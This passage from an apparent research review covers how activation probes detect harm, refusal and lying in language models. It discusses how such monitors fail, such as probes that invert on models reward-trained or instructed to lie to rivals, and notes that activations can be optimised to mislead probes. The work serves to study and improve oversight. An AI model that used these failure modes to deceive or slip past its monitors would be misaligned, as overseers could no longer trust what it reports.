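Suppose A refused requests 1 and 2, B refused 3 and 4, and both models' readers gave the four requests the same scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. Pairing each request A refused with each one it answered gives four pairs, and the refused request scores higher in three of them, so π_AB is 0.75. B refused the requests that A answered, so π_BA is 0.25 and Π is 0. Π is 0 for any score that is the same for both models, including one that reflects only wording. If each model's score instead followed its own refusals perfectly, both AUROCs would be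 1 and so would Π. In practice, the probability that a model's reply would open with a typical refusal word gave a Π of 0.45 to 0.49, which is a reference value for a score that reflects the model's decision whether to refuse.

### What the two positions reveal

On a set of 1,048 prompts, Latent Guard's median Π was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. On harmful prompts alone, the score at the end of the request ranked refused prompts above answered ones with an AUROC of 0.71. This AUROC fell to 0.59 when the comparison was limited to prompts that the other models refused equally often, while the score just before the reply still reached 0.76.

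To measure detection, the researchers used 2,248 requests reworded so that harmful ones looked more innocent and harmless ones more suspicious. They set each reader's threshold so that it flagged the same share of harmless prompts as the model refused, typically 4.5%. The figures in the table are medians across models.

| Method | Π | AUROC for harm | Harmful prompts caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
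| Latent Guard, end of request | 0.05 | 0.62 | 23% |
| Linear probe, end of request | 0.09 | 0.81 | 32% |
| Latent Guard, just before reply | 0.42 | 0.78 | 44% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0 | 0.75 | 24% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | 0 | 0.79 | 33% |
| The model's own refusals | – | – | 32% |

The linear probe and both text-only classifiers were trained on the same 4,000 examples. The sentence-embedding classifier, which works like Seo and colleagues' encoder, is a stronger baseline than word counts. It did about as well as the linear probe overall. The probe's reading at the end of the request was therefore largely independent of refusal, but it detected no more harm than a text classifier could.

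The linear probe did beat this baseline on one kind of rewording, which made harmful requests look legitimate, by about 0.11 AUROC. Probes were also much better at avoiding false alarms on harmless requests with alarming words, although their training data had included similar prompts. With the threshold set on those requests alone, the linear probe caught 47 percentage points more harmful prompts than refusal did, while a neural network on sentence embeddings caught only 3 points more. But at that threshold, the linear probe flagged 59% of another group of suspicious-looking harmless prompts, while the models refused 4% of them.

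Just before the reply, Latent Guard flagged 44% of harmful prompts, while the models refused 32%. The typical gain within a model was smaller than this difference, at about 7 points, but it was clear in 12 of the 15 models. At that position, Latent Guard flagged about 94% of the harmful prompts that the model refused and 18% of those it answered, so the gain had to come from the prompts the model answered.

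A positive Π doesn't prove that this reader detects a plan to refuse. If one model represents a borderline request as more harmful than another does, and refuses it for that reason, a pure reading of judgment would also follow each model's own refusals. Mishra and colleagues have other evidence for their interpretation:

- Readers built from the difference between refused and answered prompts caught about as many harmful prompts, 40% to 44%.
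- The researchers counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this rule counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in other words.
- Training a linear probe on more examples labelled for harm made it worse at this position. With 100 examples per class it caught 8 points more than refusal did, but with 2,000 it caught about 2 points fewer, and its Π fell from 0.25 to 0.12.

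The last result is hard to explain if the useful signal is a judgment of harm, because more harm labels should then help. Of the 38 readers, those with a Π of at least 0.25 beat refusal by 4 to 10 points, and none with a Π of 0.18 or less clearly beat it. The audit suggests that much of the gain comes from near-refusals that the fixed list of phrases missed. However, the audit sampled from all answered prompts rather than only those the reader flagged, and a few of the flagged replies that the researchers examined complied fully.

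The harm direction in Llorente-Saguer's results also depends heavily on the choice of tokens. Reading the last token after the request gave a direction 73° from the one found by taking maximum values over the prompt's content tokens, at the same layer and with the same prompts.

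## Test sets and edits that separate the property from its confounds

Mishra and colleagues separated a judgment of harm from a plan to refuse by finding requests on which models disagreed. Researchers who study truth and lying have deliberately built similar cases into conflict test sets, where the target property and a named confound predict opposite labels.

### True and false answers under the same persona

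Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether lie detectors flag false statements a model makes while playing a character. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B fifteen personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of the Star Trek universe. For each persona, they wrote roughly 100 yes-or-no questions that the character would get wrong, such as whether the Earth travels around the Sun. Each model answered every question twice in a short sentence, once in character and once as the ordinary assistant. The researchers kept 1,486 questions that all three models answered correctly as the assistant and wrongly in character, which gives 8,916 answers. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as the assistant.

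In this version, every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt, so a probe could score perfectly just by recognising the prompt. A second version therefore puts both answers after the persona prompt, so that the prompt no longer predicts the label. The true answer is then less probable than the false one and departs from the model's instructions, which is the reverse of what usually holds.

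They also built three smaller conflict test sets:

- **Likelihood** (200 answers). A quiz awards a point for each false answer. After sixteen rounds, most of them answered falsely, the model finds another false answer more probable than the true one.
- **Persona belief** (200 answers). The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt says that the reply may agree or disagree with her.
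- **Compliance** (400 answers). The prompt demands a number in square brackets, but the true answer to 7 + 6 appears as (13) and a false one as [11]. Other examples demand round brackets, so the shape of the bracket doesn't give the label away.

The table gives AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones on Llama. The first nine rows are linear probes that were built with earlier researchers' methods and differ mainly in their training data.

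| Training data | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True and false statements, no chat format | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after "honest" or "dishonest" instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
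| Facts after "honest" or "untruthful" instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Yes or no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
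| Yes or no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' own mixture | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Eight of the nine earlier probes inverted on compliance. The ninth scored 0.956 on compliance but only 0.196 on the original persona answers, so its compliance score shouldn't be counted as a success. Fewer probes inverted on the other models, with seven of the nine inverting on Gemma 3 and four on Gemma 4.

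The third row is the instruction-pair probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which had scored at least 0.96 in its original tests. It fell from 0.862 to 0.438 once the prompt no longer revealed the label. Inserting an answer the model would not have given may disturb the activations, but that alone can't explain the failures. When the researchers put both answers after the assistant prompt instead, this probe scored 0.819, and the "Did you lie?" probe rose from 0.328 to 0.991.

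Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that likelihood and compliance explain much of the drop under the persona prompt. But a probe's score on the compliance set is a poor predictor of its score under that prompt. The two earlier probes that did best under the persona prompt, with 0.901 and 0.885, scored 0.032 and 0.105 on compliance. Obeying the compliance set's rule about brackets may have little in common with staying in character.

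Their own probe provides better evidence. Its training data include true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, along with negated versions. They added yes-or-no questions with instructions to answer incorrectly, and labelled both answers by whether they were factually correct. In these examples, the true answer contradicts the instruction, and the model assigns more than 99% of the probability to the false one.

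Adding those forced wrong answers raised the AUROC under the persona prompt from 0.885 to 0.976 on Llama, from 0.668 to 0.900 on Gemma 3 and from 0.215 to 0.988 on Gemma 4 (the second row of the table gives the scores without them). The extra topic, chemical symbols, doesn't explain the gain on Llama, where a version without that topic still scored 0.975.

The perfect scores on the conflict sets are less impressive, as the researchers acknowledge, because they designed the training data to break those links. The tests that put both answers under the same prompt are more informative. The probe scored 0.976 under the persona prompt and 0.978 under the assistant prompt. True answers go against the instructions under one prompt and follow them under the other, so a probe that tracked only compliance or only defiance would have failed one of the two tests. The probe did worst on fictional worlds.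 For a wizard from the Harry Potter books, it scored 0.892 under the persona prompt on Llama and 0.693 on Gemma 3.

### When two labels are identical in training

In the persona experiments, the researchers could compare training sets with and without the conflict. Jayabahu studied what a probe can learn when its training set contains no conflict. In the ally and rival game, the system prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The model uses one of two letters to report the bit to an ally or its opposite to a rival. The prompt redefines the letters in every trial, so the letter alone does not indicate the answer.

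| Who asks | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are the same label. A "truth probe" and a "prescribed-answer probe" trained on these trials with the same procedure are therefore the same probe, because they are trained on the same activations and labels. Perfect accuracy on held-out ally trials can't show which name is right. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

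On rival trials, the prescribed answer A is 1 exactly when the truth T is 0. For any score s, therefore,

AUROC for A = P(s is higher when T = 0 than when T = 1) = 1 − AUROC for T.

If the probe scores 0.1 as a truth probe on rival trials, it must score 0.9 as a prescribed-answer probe, whatever the model represents, because the two sets of labels are opposite on those trials.

Jayabahu then trained some models with reinforcement learning, rewarding true answers to allies and false ones to rivals, and prompted other models to deceive rivals. The probes read the last layer at the position just before the model's answer letter. The last two columns of the table give AUROCs for the secret bit on the same held-out rival trials.

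| Model | False answers to rivals | Trained on ally trials | Trained on ally and rival trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained, three runs | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reward-trained | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained with other settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
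| Mistral-7B, reward-trained | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The secret bit could still be decoded from Gemma's activations after reward training, because the probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations on which the other probe scored 0.006. The better probe also isn't just the other one with its sign flipped. It had to rank the secret bit correctly for both allies and rivals, and no weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the user's role can do that.

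The probe trained on both kinds of trial also had about 700 examples instead of 350. Jayabahu didn't compare training sets of equal size, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from separating the two labels.

The last two models gave every rival the same answer, which was wrong whenever the bit was 0, in about half the trials. The probes trained on their ally trials did not invert. Identical training labels don't determine what a probe tracks, so it need not track the prescribed answer.

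Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, had noticed the same ambiguity. They fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt named "Alice" and make systematic errors when it named "Bob", such as accepting a sum whose first digit was one too high. They trained probes on Alice's prompts, then scored them on Bob's, using only examples where Alice and Bob would disagree. Probes in the middle layers mostly tracked the correct answer, but results became less predictable in later layers. Jayabahu's ally-trained probes likewise inverted only in later layers.

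Lu found that correctness and self-judgement can also conflict when a model hasn't been instructed or trained to lie. Even a direction based on correctness labels alone ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct ones that it rejected, with AUROCs of 0.567 to 0.874 across the eight transfers. Correctness and self-judgement usually agree, so an ordinary test set would hide this. Lu kept only questions on which the model gave both right and wrong answers and judged them confidently, so the result doesn't show how common such conflicts are in normal use.

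Deception probes trained on pairs of instructions have a milder version of the problem. Their label is whether the prompt asked for deception, which often coincides with whether the model lied. Suppose half the test trials use each instruction, and the model lies at rate d_h under the honest one and d_d under the deceptive one. Jayabahu shows that the two labels then agree at the rate

½[(1 − d_h) + d_d].

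With one of its two instructions softened, Gemma lied to rivals in 0% of trials under one instruction and 89% under the other, so the labels for instruction and behavior agreed in 94.5% of all trials. Only the other 5.5% could show which label a probe tracks, so finding 25 of them would take about 455 trials. If a model obeys both instructions perfectly, the labels never differ, and no number of trials is enough.

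### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers often train a new probe for each prompt, even when they want to compare the same model under different prompts. Jayabahu tested this practice on Llama-3.1-8B with 15 wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals. Probes refitted on each wording's ally trials had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, which suggests that some wordings reverse the model's representation of truth.

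Jayabahu then trained one probe on a reference wording, froze it and applied it to the other 14 wordings. Its AUROCs were 0.875 to 1.000, with no inversions. The scores of 0.080 and 0.986 mentioned earlier came from the refitted and frozen probes, respectively, for one of these wordings. Among pairs of wordings that produced similar rates of deception, the refitted scores differed by a median of 0.335 and the frozen ones by 0.025. Much of the apparent effect of the prompt therefore came from refitting the probe for each wording.

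Noël found that the direction can depend heavily on the prompt. Directions for recognising a test had an average cosine similarity of 0.9995 when they came from different examples with the same surrounding wording, but only 0.37 when the wording differed. Ying and colleagues' comparison of directions showed that two directions with a low cosine similarity can still rank examples similarly, so Jayabahu's scores are more direct evidence than these cosines that refitting matters.

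Freezing a probe isn't always better than refitting it. Jayabahu also built a version of the game in which the model had to infer the bit, for example by comparing the lengths of two queues. On one model, a frozen probe from the original game fell to 0.282, while a probe refitted on the new task reached 1.000. A frozen probe applies the same measurement to both tasks, but that measurement may not suit the new one. Reporting both scores at least shows when the conclusion depends on which probe is used.

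In the original game the prompt states the bit, so a probe with a perfect score may be reading a retained copy of the prompt. Jayabahu considers this the most important limitation, and the inference task addresses it by making the model infer the bit. Probes could decode a stated bit by layer 4 of Gemma. When an instructed Gemma model had to infer the bit, probes stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in deeper layers, which is evidence against simple copying. From layer 28 onwards, probes trained on two templates for the inference task also scored 0.93 to 0.98 on two others.

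However, none of the models tested on the inference task deceived rivals reliably, so Jayabahu did not reproduce the contrast between 0.006 and 1.000 on that task. The main experiments also use a single game with one-letter answers. Training on both roles requires labelled examples of deception, which developers may not have for a model they haven't yet caught lying. Jayabahu doesn't claim that perfect aliasing caused the inversions in other studies.

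### Edits that change only the confound

A conflict test set can miss a smaller influence from the confound, such as the one in the mixed score T + αN. Klein measured this influence directly by editing texts to change the confound but not the target. As in Klein's simulation, a sensitivity of 0 means no net shift in score, and 1 means that changing the confound moves the score as far as changing the target would.

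The targets in these experiments were sentiment and occupation, which are easier to label than truth or deception. People had rewritten restaurant reviews to change the opinion of the food but not of the service. A language model swapped pronouns, other gendered words and first names in biographies of surgeons and nurses. The model also edited Amazon reviews to add or remove either negation ("doesn't work" became "fails") or references to the writer ("Would recommend" became "I would recommend").

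Klein had two language models check the edits without telling them which text was the original. An edit was used only if both models rated the target as unchanged and reported no other major change in meaning. The check passed 93% of the gender edits but only 41% of the food edits. Klein also made placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms. These typically moved scores by 1% to 6% of the gap between the classes, so larger shifts are unlikely to come from rewording alone. However, the placebo edits were smaller than the food edits, which makes the comparison between those two less exact.

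The table covers probes whose AUROCs were statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01. In their training data, the confound matched the target in 90% of examples.

| Target | Edited confound | Best AUROC, Qwen / Gemma | Sensitivity, Qwen2.5-7B | Sensitivity, Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.966 / 0.979 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
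| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.998 / 0.998 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative review | Negation | 0.992 / 0.994 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative review | First person | 0.993 / 0.994 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

On Qwen, changing only a person's gender could move the occupation score by 9% or 42% of the distance between nurse and surgeon, depending on which of the equally accurate probes a researcher chose. AUROC did not help with this choice, because among probes close to the best, its rank correlation with sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across the settings.

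Checking that a probe responds to the target doesn't solve this either. When people changed the opinion of the service, the scores of all the leading service probes moved by 84% to 119% of the gap between the classes, but their sensitivity to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the convergent evidence was similar across the probes, but the discriminant evidence was very different.

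### Training data that break the link

A probe can pick up a confound that has no natural relation to its target. About two-thirds of ordinary Amazon reviews refer to the writer, whether they are positive or negative. But when Klein selected training reviews so that first-person wording agreed with negative sentiment in 90% of cases, typical probes had a sensitivity of 0.12 to 0.17 to that wording. Under the same training correlation, their sensitivity to negation, which is naturally more common in negative reviews, was only 0.05 to 0.06.

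If a stable feature and a confound both predict the label in training, a classifier can't distinguish them, as *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) illustrates with a simple linear model. The forced wrong answers probably helped von Klinski and colleagues' probe by making compliance a bad predictor of truth in part of its training data.

When Klein balanced the training data so that the confound was equally common in both target classes, sensitivity fell to within 0.08 of zero for the leading probes in the gender and Amazon experiments. Balancing worked less well on the restaurant reviews. On Qwen, the median sensitivity to food was 0.07, but the median absolute shift was 0.25. Food edits still moved the scores of individual reviews up and down, and the shifts partly cancelled out in the average. This matters for a monitor because it has to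 judge one text at a time.

Because researchers can't always collect balanced data, Klein tried choosing among the existing probes by their AUROC on held-out conflict examples instead of ordinary ones. On Qwen, with the 90% correlation, this reduced sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.54 for food, from 0.22 to 0.13 for gender and from 0.17 to 0.11 for first-person wording. When the candidates included a probe that first removed directions associated with the confound, the figures fell further, to 0.34, 0.03 and 0.07. Average AUROC on ordinary examples fell by at most 0.012. Conflict scores are therefore useful for choosing a probe, though they can't validate it.

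The edits are imperfect. Two other language models judged that 12% to 22% of the accepted negation edits had changed the opinion, its strength or a fact, or had broken the text. Klein tested only linear probes, and only on two models. Making comparable edits for deception would be harder, because changing a character's incentives or instructions can change whether the same reply is a lie.

### Passing every named test

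If sound edits change a confound but barely change a probe's score, that confound has little influence on the score for texts like those in the test. Klein calls such results "necessary evidence, not construct validity", because they concern only the confounds that somebody has identified.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested the "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4. It scored 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.990 on compliance. It also scored 1.000 on the persona answers when each followed its own prompt, but 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt. It therefore ranked most of the true answers below the false ones when the model was playing a character, which the three conflict tests alone would not have revealed. The researchers conclude that there are probably more confounds to find.

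The probe may be tracking the model's own answer to the follow-up question. In *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), the probe reads the activations where the model says yes or no to a question about whether it has just lied. Training discards cases where an honest model falsely confesses, so no honest training example ends in "yes". A model playing a flat-earther might well say that it lied after an inserted statement that the Earth is round. The Nora test wouldn't necessarily reveal this, because its prompt describes a false belief without asking the model to defend it. Recording the yes-or-no answers under the persona prompt would be a simple test of this explanation.

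A probe can also pass a test partly by luck. The probe built from "Are you a helpful AI?" scored 1.000 on persona belief on Llama and 0.995 on Gemma 3, but 0.001 on Gemma 4. The replies in that set all use the same sentence and differ only in the number, so their activations may vary along few directions. Even an arbitrary direction can then produce an extreme score, as Yen's random directions showed. If an arbitrary probe were equally likely to score near 1 or near 0 on each of three independent sets, it would pass all three one time in eight. Running random directions through the same tests would show how close the real odds are to that figure. Using several differently worded sets for each confound would make a lucky pass less likely. Activations can also be optimised to mislead probes, and tests on an unaltered model cannot rule out that risk.

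## What causal interventions add

Editing a text can show what changes a probe's score, but not whether the model uses the information the probe detects. To test that, researchers change the activations while the model is running and check whether its output changes. The three common ways of doing this support different claims.

### Patching, steering and erasure

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Marks and Tegmark used it to find which activations affect LLaMA-2-13B's judgement of a statement. Their prompt gave two examples labelled "TRUE" and "FALSE", then ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and stored the activations. They then repeated the Chicago run many times, swapping in one stored activation each time, and measured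 how much each swap shifted the model towards "TRUE" over "FALSE".

Activations in three places affected the answer: the city's name, the end of the statement, and the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. Marks and Tegmark inferred that the activations at the end of the statement probably represent its truth, and they trained their probes there.

Patching replaces a whole activation vector, so it shows where relevant information is but not which direction carries it. Steering tests one direction d by adding αd to the activation h, where α sets the strength. If the output changes, the later layers respond to movement along d.

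Erasure removes a direction. For a probe with weights w, it replaces h with

h − (w·h / w·w) w.

In the two-number example from the start, w was (2, 0) and a new statement had the activation (2.5, 4). Erasure turns that activation into (0, 4), and the probe then gives every statement the same score. Other directions may carry the same information, so researchers often train and erase further probes until none does better than guessing. This method is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). If the model's output then gets worse, the model depended on something the erasure removed.

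### Making a model accept false statements

Marks and Tegmark next steered the activations at the end of the statement. They tested directions from probes trained on one kind of text, such as statements about cities, on statements about Spanish words. They scaled each direction so that adding it would change the probe's score for the average false training statement to its score for the average true one.

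Let D be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the difference between the probabilities of the two answers. The normalized indirect effect (NIE) of steering on false statements is

NIE = (D_steered − D_false) / (D_true − D_false).

For example, if D is −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and steering raises D for the false ones to 0.3, the NIE is 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. An NIE of 0 means steering had no effect, and 1 means the model calls the false statements true as confidently as it does the true ones. A reverse experiment subtracted the direction from true statements.

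| Training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
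| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

These large effects on a topic absent from the training data are good evidence that the models use something along these directions when they judge statements. However, a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to its direction's effect. The two methods' probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but their directions had very different effects on the 13B model. Training on "smaller than" statements as well as "larger than" statements made probes more accurate on the Spanish statements, but on the 13B model it reduced the effect of the difference-of-means direction from 0.71 to 0.26 for false statements.

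### Why a good probe can steer badly

A probe's weights are chosen to separate two classes, and the best separation may use numbers in the activation that the target property doesn't affect. Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, plus some noise, and the second number contains only that same noise. The ideal probe cancels the noise by subtracting the second number from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). But going from false to true raises the average of the first number by 1 and leaves the average of the second unchanged, a change of (1, 0).

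Under Marks and Tegmark's scaling, steering with the probe's weights adds (0.5, −0.5), which raises the probe's score by 1. If later layers depend only on the first number, this has half the effect on them that a real change from false to true would have. Steering with the difference of means adds (1, 0) and has the full effect.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives the general form of the best linear probe. Under standard assumptions, its weights are Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference between the class averages and Σ is the covariance within the classes. These weights usually point in a different direction from Δμ. Marks and Tegmark prove that, under similar assumptions, logistic regression approaches the same weights as the amount of data grows without limit. The difference in direction could explain much of the gap between the two methods on the 13B model, but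 not why the gap was so much smaller on the 70B model.

A probe can also put weight on directions that later layers don't use, which *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) calls "dead weight". *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions that strongly influence the model's output. This substantially improved steering, while median classification accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

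Ying and colleagues found a different mismatch when they steered Llama-3.1-8B with the truth directions they had isolated. For each of 1,024 factual questions, they subtracted the log probability of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, from that of the correct answer. Directions specific to one domain raised this difference by 0.05 on average, multiplying the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 1.05. The domain-general direction lowered the difference by 0.07, and the direction specific to sycophantic lying lowered it by more.

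Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, and that sycophancy is unhelpful on a test of factual knowledge. They also suggest that the general direction may only be a combination of domain-specific directions, and that the model uses the domain-specific ones. That would fit the earlier example in which the sum of three unrelated probes worked in every domain. But the interventions had small effects, and mostly changed the model's confidence in answers it already favoured.

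These results are compatible with Marks and Tegmark's because the tasks differ. Marks and Tegmark changed how a model classified a statement already in the prompt. Ying and colleagues tried to make a model favour the right answer to a question, which also requires the model to have the relevant fact. Kazei makes this point about small models. Steering them along a refusal direction changed how replies began, but steering along a correctness direction had no comparable effect. A model can always start a refusal, but a single direction can't supply the specific fact needed for a correct answer.

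### Information that a model does not use

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP in *Amnesic Probing* to find out which grammatical information the language model BERT needs to predict words. They erased one property at a time from the last layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any erasure, BERT identified 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest label | Words correct, random directions removed | Words correct, property erased |
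| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Probes detected phrase boundaries far more accurately than guessing, but erasing the boundaries did not hurt BERT's word prediction at all. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use the boundaries in earlier layers. To erase grammatical relations, INLP removed 738 directions, and word-prediction accuracy fell to 7.1%. Removing that many random directions did almost as much damage, so the drop is only weak evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations to predict words.

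These results come from sentences in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, erasing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while erasing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. A property may therefore be useless for one version of a task and slightly useful for another.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) varied whether a model's training task required a property such as verb tense. Probes detected the property about equally well whether or not the task required it.

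A truth probe can also be accurate even when steering along its direction rarely makes the model answer truthfully. In Jayabahu's game, a probe trained on both ally and rival trials perfectly separated the two values of the secret bit in a Gemma model that always lied to rivals. Steering along the probe's direction produced at most 2 truthful answers in 1,000, even when the added vector was longer than a typical activation.

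After a null result like this, a probe may still work as a monitor, and the model may still use the property. It may have used the information at an earlier layer, or it may use another copy of it. Ying and colleagues found five orthogonal directions that each separated true from false, so erasing one could leave plenty of information about truth in the model.

### Side effects

An intervention may change the output by altering something other than its target. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can put weight on a correlated feature even when the target's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. This happens if the correlated feature also separates the examples closest to the probe's boundary, because using both gives the probe a wider margin between the classes. Erasing the probe's direction then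 damages the correlated feature too.

For example, suppose an activation consists of a number for truth and a number for familiarity, and the model answers "TRUE" whenever familiarity is positive. A truth probe with weights (1, 1) depends on both numbers. Erasing the probe's direction changes an activation of (3, 1) to (1, −1), which changes the model's answer to "FALSE". A researcher might conclude that the model had been using truth, although it used only familiarity.

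Elazar and colleagues tested whether erasing a property from BERT's representations also removed other information. After the erasure, they gave BERT the property's correct value and retrained its final layer. Word-prediction accuracy recovered for most properties but reached only 74% for grammatical relations, so erasing those had removed other information too. Kumar and colleagues still consider this erasure method, called amnesic probing, flawed because it depends on the probe using only the intended property.

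Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how fully an intervention changes the target property (completeness) and how little it changes other properties (selectivity). They judged both with separate probes, trained on data in which the properties were independent. Their overall score, reliability, is the harmonic mean of the two.

The target was whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and the other property was the number of a nearby noun, as in "the boy with the keys". The results for BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting, include these:

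| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INLP (erases the property) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| AlterRep (swaps singular and plural) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (swaps them with a nonlinear probe) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Making an intervention stronger eventually reduced its selectivity, and no method was reliable at every layer. AlterRep used the same classifiers as INLP, so the difference between their results comes from swapping a value instead of erasing it. Canby and colleagues point out that a sentence can have a plural subject, but not one without grammatical number. An activation produced by erasing number may therefore match no real input, which makes the model's reaction and the checking probes' scores hard to interpret. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, also on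 grammatical tasks.

Steering can push activations outside their normal range. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicting instructions, one steering setting appeared to produce the intended behaviour in 27.6% of replies, but 98.3% of the replies were repetition loops. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* limits this problem by adjusting every direction until it changes the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same small amount. This makes comparisons between directions fairer, although directions matched on neutral text may still disrupt the task to different degrees.

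Another useful check is to compare adding a direction with subtracting it. If the direction carries a property that the model uses, the two should usually have opposite effects. Adding and subtracting Kazei's correctness direction had similar effects, which depended mainly on the size of the change, so they looked like general disruption.

### Effects that fit more than one meaning

Even a clear causal effect doesn't establish what a direction represents. Marks and Tegmark's probes for likely text generally classified truth poorly. Yet on the 13B model, the difference-of-means direction for likely text moved false Spanish statements 70% of the way to "TRUE", nearly as far as the direction trained on cities. Likely statements in that test set are almost always true, so the model may use likelihood as evidence of truth.

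Intervening on a direction for "what I am expected to say" would also change a model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested Bürger and colleagues' truth probe on a Gemma model instructed to answer factual questions wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, then removed some of them. Removing features that both aligned with the probe and strongly influenced the model's answer changed 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only aligned with the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

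Part of this difference arises because the researchers chose the first set for its influence on the answer. When they chose the features using half the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% versus 8.5%.

In one test on 800 statements, removing these features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to the loss of evidence for "True". But the model had been told to answer incorrectly. If it first judged whether a statement was true and then reversed its answer, making statements seem less true should have produced more "True" answers. The result fits features that favour the answer "True" better than features that represent whether a statement is true. This is only suggestive, because the model still answered correctly 40% of the time.

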